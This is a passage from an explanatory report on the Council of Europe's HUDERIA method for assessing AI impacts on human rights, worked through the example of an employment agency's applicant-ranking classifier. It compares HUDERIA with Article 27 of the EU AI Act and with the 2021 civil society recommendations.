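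The Council was probably right to leave out the formula, but it also left out the proposal's descriptions of each level, which are useful without any arithmetic. "Low" reversibility, for instance, covers harms that people can overcome only with serious difficulty and lasting effects, such as economic loss. The agency could borrow these descriptions and write a reason beside each grade. It could also decide in advance, for example, that any serious harm that is hard to reverse goes to the top of the list unless there is good evidence that it is unlikely.

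### Whether improbable harms can wait

The two texts treat probability differently in the full assessment. Leslie and colleagues used it in the preliminary score but then, following UN guidance on business and human rights, ranked harms by severity and either left probability out or considered it only afterwards. In the adopted method, teams assess probability alongside severity and use both to decide which harms to deal with first.

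Suppose that applicants disclose illnesses to explain gaps in their work history, and that a security failure at the supplier could expose this information. The leak would be severe and almost impossible to reverse, but unlikely. The ranking problem is less severe for most people but much more likely. Under the Turing proposal, the agency would deal with the leak first, while under the adopted method it could start with the ranking.

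The adopted approach is closer to Article 16 of the treaty, which mentions both severity and probability, and it makes sense for an agency with little money. But probability is often the grade with the least evidence, and a low estimate gives a team a convenient reason to postpone an expensive measure. Leslie and colleagues guarded against this with a general rule that a team may choose the order in which it addresses harms but must address them all. The Council did not keep the rule, but it does accept one reason for acting early, which is that delay could make a harm harder to reverse.

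### Avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate

The fourth element is the mitigation plan. The Council of Europe suggests choosing measures from a "mitigation hierarchy" with four levels, starting with the most preferred:

- **Avoid.** The agency changes its plans so that the harm does not arise. It could drop the ranking and use the software only to check that applications are complete.
- **Mitigate.** The agency keeps the ranking but makes the harm smaller or less likely. It could add a field for unpaid care to the form, remove gaps from the data and show officers 40 names instead of 20.
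- **Restore.** The agency returns people to a situation similar or equivalent to the one they were in before. It could offer wrongly rejected applicants the next comparable contract.
- **Compensate.** The agency pays for lost wages, or makes up for the loss in some other way, where this is feasible and the other measures are impossible or ineffective.

Before launch, only the first two levels are relevant, because nobody has been harmed yet. Later, the agency may need several levels at once, such as correcting the classifier while offering contracts to people it ranked unfairly. The order matters because compensating the few rejected applicants who complain could cost less than repairing the classifier, but the others it ranks unfairly would keep losing contracts.

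Removing employment gaps from the data may achieve less than it appears to, since a classifier can often infer them from the dates of previous jobs. The agency would have to repeat its test on old applications to find out. It could also introduce the system in one office first, since the Council counts gradual introduction as a possible mitigation measure.

Mantelero takes a stricter view of the second level. He argues that mitigating a risk to human rights should mean making it less likely, because making it less severe implies accepting some harm to a right. He concedes that some risk may remain, in which case he says an organisation should prepare further measures such as compensation. On this view, lengthening the shortlist is a weak response to discrimination, because the carers who rank below 40th are no better off.

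The Council also notes that the team can return to the zero questions at this point. If the necessary repairs cost more than the classifier saves, the points scheme or the lottery may be the better choice.

### Remedies for applicants

HUDERIA creates no right to a remedy. Whether a rejected applicant can claim compensation or have a decision overturned depends on national and international law. The Council asks users to consider whether existing complaint and accountability mechanisms cover the AI system, and to give people clear information they can use in proceedings.

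Applicants to the agency would need to know that a classifier ranked them, what mainly determined their ranking and where to complain. They would also need a quick answer to any complaint, since one that takes three months would be useless for a six-week contract. The agency could let applicants ask an officer to read their application before the vacancy closes, and give that officer the power to add them to the shortlist.

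Complaints will not reveal every harm, because an applicant sees only her own rejection and cannot tell that carers as a group rank low. The agency has to look for such patterns itself.

### Reviewing the assessment

The Council recommends reviewing the assessment in every phase of a system's life until its retirement, and more often where conditions change quickly. It leaves the timing and triggers to users. Changes to the system or to the world around it can make a review necessary. For example, the agency's supplier might retrain the classifier, the agency might start using it for permanent jobs, or a factory closure might bring in thousands of applicants unlike those in the old records.

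A fixed review schedule, such as once a year, is easy to enforce but can leave a new fault unnoticed for months. The agency would do better to combine an annual review with a list of events that require an immediate one.

It also needs data on people the classifier ranks low, since placement records do not show who was wrongly rejected. Suppose 8,000 applications a year never reach a shortlist. Officers could read a random 300 of them without seeing the ranks. If they found 15 suitable applicants, or 5%, the classifier would probably be missing about 400 a year.

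### What a finished plan contains

According to the Council, the fourth element should produce a clear description of the measures, the responsibilities of everyone involved, a plan for monitoring and reassessment and, where appropriate, an accessible outline of the remedies. The Council sketches a record with headings for the area of concern, possible harm, result of the assessment and mitigation approach. The example below adds two rows at the end, for responsibility and monitoring.

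| Heading | Possible entry for the agency |
|---|---|
| Area of concern | Equality and non-discrimination |
| Possible harm | Carers rank too low for an officer to see them |
| Result of the assessment | Serious; reaches 75% of carers; hard to reverse after repeated rejections; probable, according to the test on old applications |
| Mitigation approach | Remove gaps from the data, add a field for unpaid care, retrain and test again |
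| Responsibility | The supplier retrains; the head of placements approves the result |
| Monitoring | Compare carers' ranks with other applicants' every month; suspend the ranking if the difference persists for three months |

Leslie and colleagues proposed a fuller plan that would also explain why some measures come first, state how much time and money the organisation has committed, and describe how it will use its influence over suppliers. The commitment of resources is the most useful of these, because a plan without a budget is easy to approve and then ignore. Responsibilities are also hard to settle without the Council of Europe's guidance on roles, which is due by 31 December 2026 under its committee's terms of reference.

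A poor plan is often recognisable from its wording. It may list "human oversight" as a measure without specifying what the officer can see or change, or assign a task to "the team" with no name or date. It may grade a harm as improbable without citing a test. Mantelero warns against assessments that describe the affected rights in general terms and then propose measures without evidence that they would reduce the risk. Staff training is a common example. Training placement officers to recognise bias would not help a carer ranked 35th if the officers still saw only the first 20 names.

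## Who uses HUDERIA and how it compares with the EU's assessment

Two years after the CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, no completed assessment of a real AI system appears to be public. The Council of Europe has run training courses and expert meetings, but these do not show that the method has helped anyone find or prevent harm.

### Training, meetings and reported pilots

The Council of Europe held its first HUDERIA Academy, a training course for about 90 people, in Strasbourg on 16–18 June 2025. Participants included officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives, according to the Council's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025). The HUDERIA Platform followed on 19–20 June so that 20 to 25 technical experts could comment on how practical the method is. The Council did not name any system that either group assessed, or any change to a system that resulted.

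The Platform met for a second time in February 2026 under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) lists an online tool, the needs of the private sector and the usability of the COBRA resources among the agenda items. *The Council of Europe Expert Group*, by RegHorizon, a participant's firm, gives simpler tools "that work in real environments" as a priority. This may mean practitioners find the current resources hard to use, but it is only one account.

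The Council then scheduled an Academy for local authorities for 17–19 November 2026, according to a committee document from the Council of Europe (2026). The call for applicants, republished by fundsforNGOs, offered places to one elected official and one staff member from each of 20 authorities. The course could lead to use of HUDERIA, since these authorities may run their own AI systems, but no results appear to be public yet.

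BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots by Norway, Spain and some EU bodies, but no official source appears to confirm them. The same article claims that HUDERIA became part of the treaty's implementation guidance in mid-2025. That is hard to reconcile with the Model, in which the CAI wrote a few months later that HUDERIA is not a means of implementing the treaty.

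Some organisations may have used HUDERIA privately, since nobody has to report using it. The COBRA resources also received final approval less than a year ago. But without a published case, outsiders cannot tell whether the method finds harms that another would miss. An employment agency, for example, could provide good evidence by publishing its grades for each harm, the changes it made, and how carers ranked before and after those changes.

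The Catalan data protection authority has published more about its own method for assessing impacts on fundamental rights. It presented a model with a guide and use cases in January 2025, according to DigiMed's *Policy impact & dissemination*. In October 2026 it released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. Use cases let readers check a method's reasoning, though they do not prove that the method prevents harm.

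### What Article 27 requires

The EU's AI Act will require a similar assessment from certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. The requirement is in Article 27, which is reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*.

| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any public or private body that chooses to | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems |
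| Which systems | Any AI system | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure |
| When | At any stage, with reviews until retirement | Before first use, with updates if the deployer considers the information out of date |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
| Who receives the result | Nobody, unless the organisation shares it | The market surveillance authority, a national regulator |
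| If nobody does it | No legal consequence | A breach of EU law |

A deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

If the employment agency is a public body in an EU country, it will have to carry out this assessment for its classifier, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. A private recruiter that uses the same classifier to fill private-sector jobs normally will not have to, although a carer who is wrongly rejected suffers the same harm. A public agency in the United Kingdom has no such duty either, but all three organisations can use HUDERIA.

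Article 27 contains no penalty of its own. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not for breaching Article 27. Member states set other penalties and decide how far to fine their own public authorities, so the financial risk to an agency that broke the law by skipping the assessment could vary widely between countries.

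EU lawmakers postponed the start of the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The questions follow the items in Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, among other matters. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

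The Commission also invited deployers of different sizes, from a mix of sectors and countries, to test the draft on one of their own systems. This is closer to a real trial than anything the Council has announced for HUDERIA.

A deployer who needs help with grading could use Mantelero's May 2026 note for EU-funded research, which includes a worked case study and examples of how AI can affect particular rights. Rijo explains that the note's four levels, from low to very high, reflect the likelihood of harm, the number of people at risk, the gravity of the damage and the difficulty of repairing it. These factors are essentially HUDERIA's four variables, so a team using HUDERIA could borrow the note's levels, since the Council did not supply any. The note is ethics advice, not official EU guidance, and it does not mention the postponement.

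Deployers may also refer to their data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for high-risk processing of personal data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes a more favourable view in ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, because deployers must still assess the effects on other rights. Mantelero reviewed past practice and found that data protection assessments gave limited attention to other rights, which supports EDRi's concern. The agency's data protection assessment could cover the storage of health information thoroughly without examining whether carers rank lower.

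### One assessment for both purposes

One of HUDERIA's stated aims is to be compatible with the EU's assessment, and the two require much of the same work. The agency could use COBRA to describe the system, the people affected and the risks, and its mitigation plan to describe complaint channels and responses to harm. It would have to add how often it will use the classifier, because COBRA does not specifically cover this. It would also have to check its oversight against the supplier's instructions.

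Starting with the Article 27 questionnaire would not work as well, because the agency could complete it without considering whether a lottery would be better than a classifier or including applicants' views. The agency would therefore do best to complete HUDERIA first and transfer the relevant parts to the EU template. But it could not stop early if it judged the impacts insignificant during HUDERIA's triage, because Article 27 would still require an assessment.

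HUDERIA also gives democracy and the rule of law their own entries. The risks under democracy include disinformation, manipulation and the use of algorithms to screen political candidates. The rule of law entry covers judicial independence, access to justice and bodies that oversee governments or fight corruption. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is about harm to people and groups, so damage to an institution is harder to place. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because Article 1 of the Act lists democracy and the rule of law among the rights it protects. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) has recommended that the EU's assessment also cover collective and societal harms.

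Suppose an election authority's chatbot gives 2% of its 500,000 users the wrong polling place in an election decided by 3,000 votes. An assessment of individual rights should identify the 10,000 people who might lose their vote. HUDERIA's entry on democracy should also lead the team to consider that nobody could trust the result, because more people were misdirected than the winning margin. The authority might not need an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, since the chatbot is meant to inform voters, not to influence them.

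HUDERIA's advantage is smaller for the employment agency. Resource F does not suggest considering democracy or the rule of law for public employment, although a public body that cannot explain its decisions raises a rule-of-law problem. The lack of grading levels also means a team may identify harm to an institution but not know how serious it is.

### The 2021 recommendations

In CAHAI's public consultation, 81% of respondents chose impact assessments as a way to govern AI, compared with 70% for audits. Before the Council settled on a method, two civil society organisations, Data & Society and ECNL, advised it on how to make the assessment effective. The table compares the main proposals in their *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* with the adopted text.

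| Recommendation in 2021 | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|
| Make the assessment a legal requirement | No legal effect |
| Let an outside public body approve systems or demand changes | No outside body |
| Define the events that trigger an assessment | Examples of relevant changes, but users choose the triggers |
| Cover the whole life of a system | Accepted |
| Put results in public registers | Publication "where appropriate" |
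| Give affected groups decision-making power, such as a vote or veto | Optional consultation, without a vote |
| Keep assessors independent, or have a public body check self-assessments | Teams can assess their own systems, with outside experts if they wish |
| Include social, economic and environmental rights | Accepted |
| Treat a harm as more severe when its impact is uncertain | No such rule |
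| Let civil society challenge the findings | No appeal against an assessment |
| Test the method in pilots across sectors | Training and expert meetings, but no confirmed pilots |

The Council accepted much of the advice on what to examine, but little of the advice to give outsiders power over the result. Data & Society and ECNL considered that power essential. They defined accountability as a relationship in which an organisation must explain itself to a "forum" that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Under HUDERIA, the employment agency can write, approve and file its own assessment without anyone outside the agency seeing the test results.

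The proposed veto is the hardest recommendation to defend. Applicants may disagree about the classifier, and it is unclear who could veto it on their behalf. An independent reviewer and a right to challenge the findings would avoid this problem. The rule on uncertainty could make every new system look dangerous, but it would stop a team from treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

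One argument for voluntary guidance is that many organisations need practical help, which a legal duty would not provide. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. HUDERIA is also available now, including in countries without an AI law, while organisations covered by Article 27 have another year before their duty begins. Data & Society and ECNL themselves wanted some parts of the method left open so that people could develop approaches for particular sectors.

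Supporters also hope that voluntary practice will become standard. A post on LexBlog predicts that parts of HUDERIA will become minimum expected practice as more countries adopt it. There is little sign of this so far, and the Council says in the Model that its resources do not set minimum standards.

The main objection to voluntary use is that careful organisations are the most likely to volunteer. A supplier that suspects its classifier discriminates has a commercial reason not to check, and HUDERIA does little to stop it from avoiding an assessment. It also does little to prevent the bad-faith assessments that Data & Society and ECNL warned about, which organisations could use to justify decisions they had already made.

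But a duty can also produce poor assessments. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the EU requirement for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

The objection is stronger where an organisation profits from the system it assesses. Making HUDERIA compulsory would not solve this, because much of its guidance is only to "consider" things, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. It would be better for a law, a funder or a buyer to require an assessment and have it checked, with HUDERIA as one way to carry it out. The EU's research programme is a partial model. Mantelero's note is not binding, but under its checklist ethics reviewers should ask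 for an assessment if a funding proposal lacks one. A government could similarly refuse to buy a classifier until it had seen a satisfactory assessment.

### General-purpose models

HUDERIA works best when a team knows what a system is for. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft letters for a bank, mark essays for a school and rank applicants for an employment agency. If its developer ran COBRA on the model alone, most of the 35 domains in Resource F could be relevant, so the list would not help the developer decide where to look first. Questions that depend less on how the model is used, such as those on cybersecurity, would be more helpful.

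The Council addresses this mainly through question B.6.7, on whether people could repurpose a system in ways that raise new concerns. Its example is a face recognition system built to confirm people's identity and later used to find petty criminals at a concert. The Council notes that open interfaces and transferable models make repurposing easier, and advises updating or repeating the assessment when it happens.

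Repeating the assessment for each new purpose suits a system that gains one only occasionally. With a general-purpose model, new uses are part of what the developer sells, and customers may find them without telling the developer, who then cannot assess them.

A workable division would have the developer assess the model's general weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and each deployer assess its own use. Suppose the employment agency replaced its classifier with a general-purpose model that read applications and chose 20. The use would be fixed again, so most of COBRA would apply as before. But the agency could not check the training data, and the developer might never have tested the model on job applications. The agency would have to run its own tests and repeat them whenever the developer updated the model, so its contract should require advance notice of updates.

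Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also places the duty to assess on the deployer of a particular high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, but HUDERIA has no separate part for these developers.

Even with the task divided, no single agency would have the data to measure the combined effect of similar systems, which the Council asks teams to consider. If 50 agencies with 10,000 applicants each a year used the same model, each could describe its reach as "moderate", while 500,000 people a year faced the same bias.
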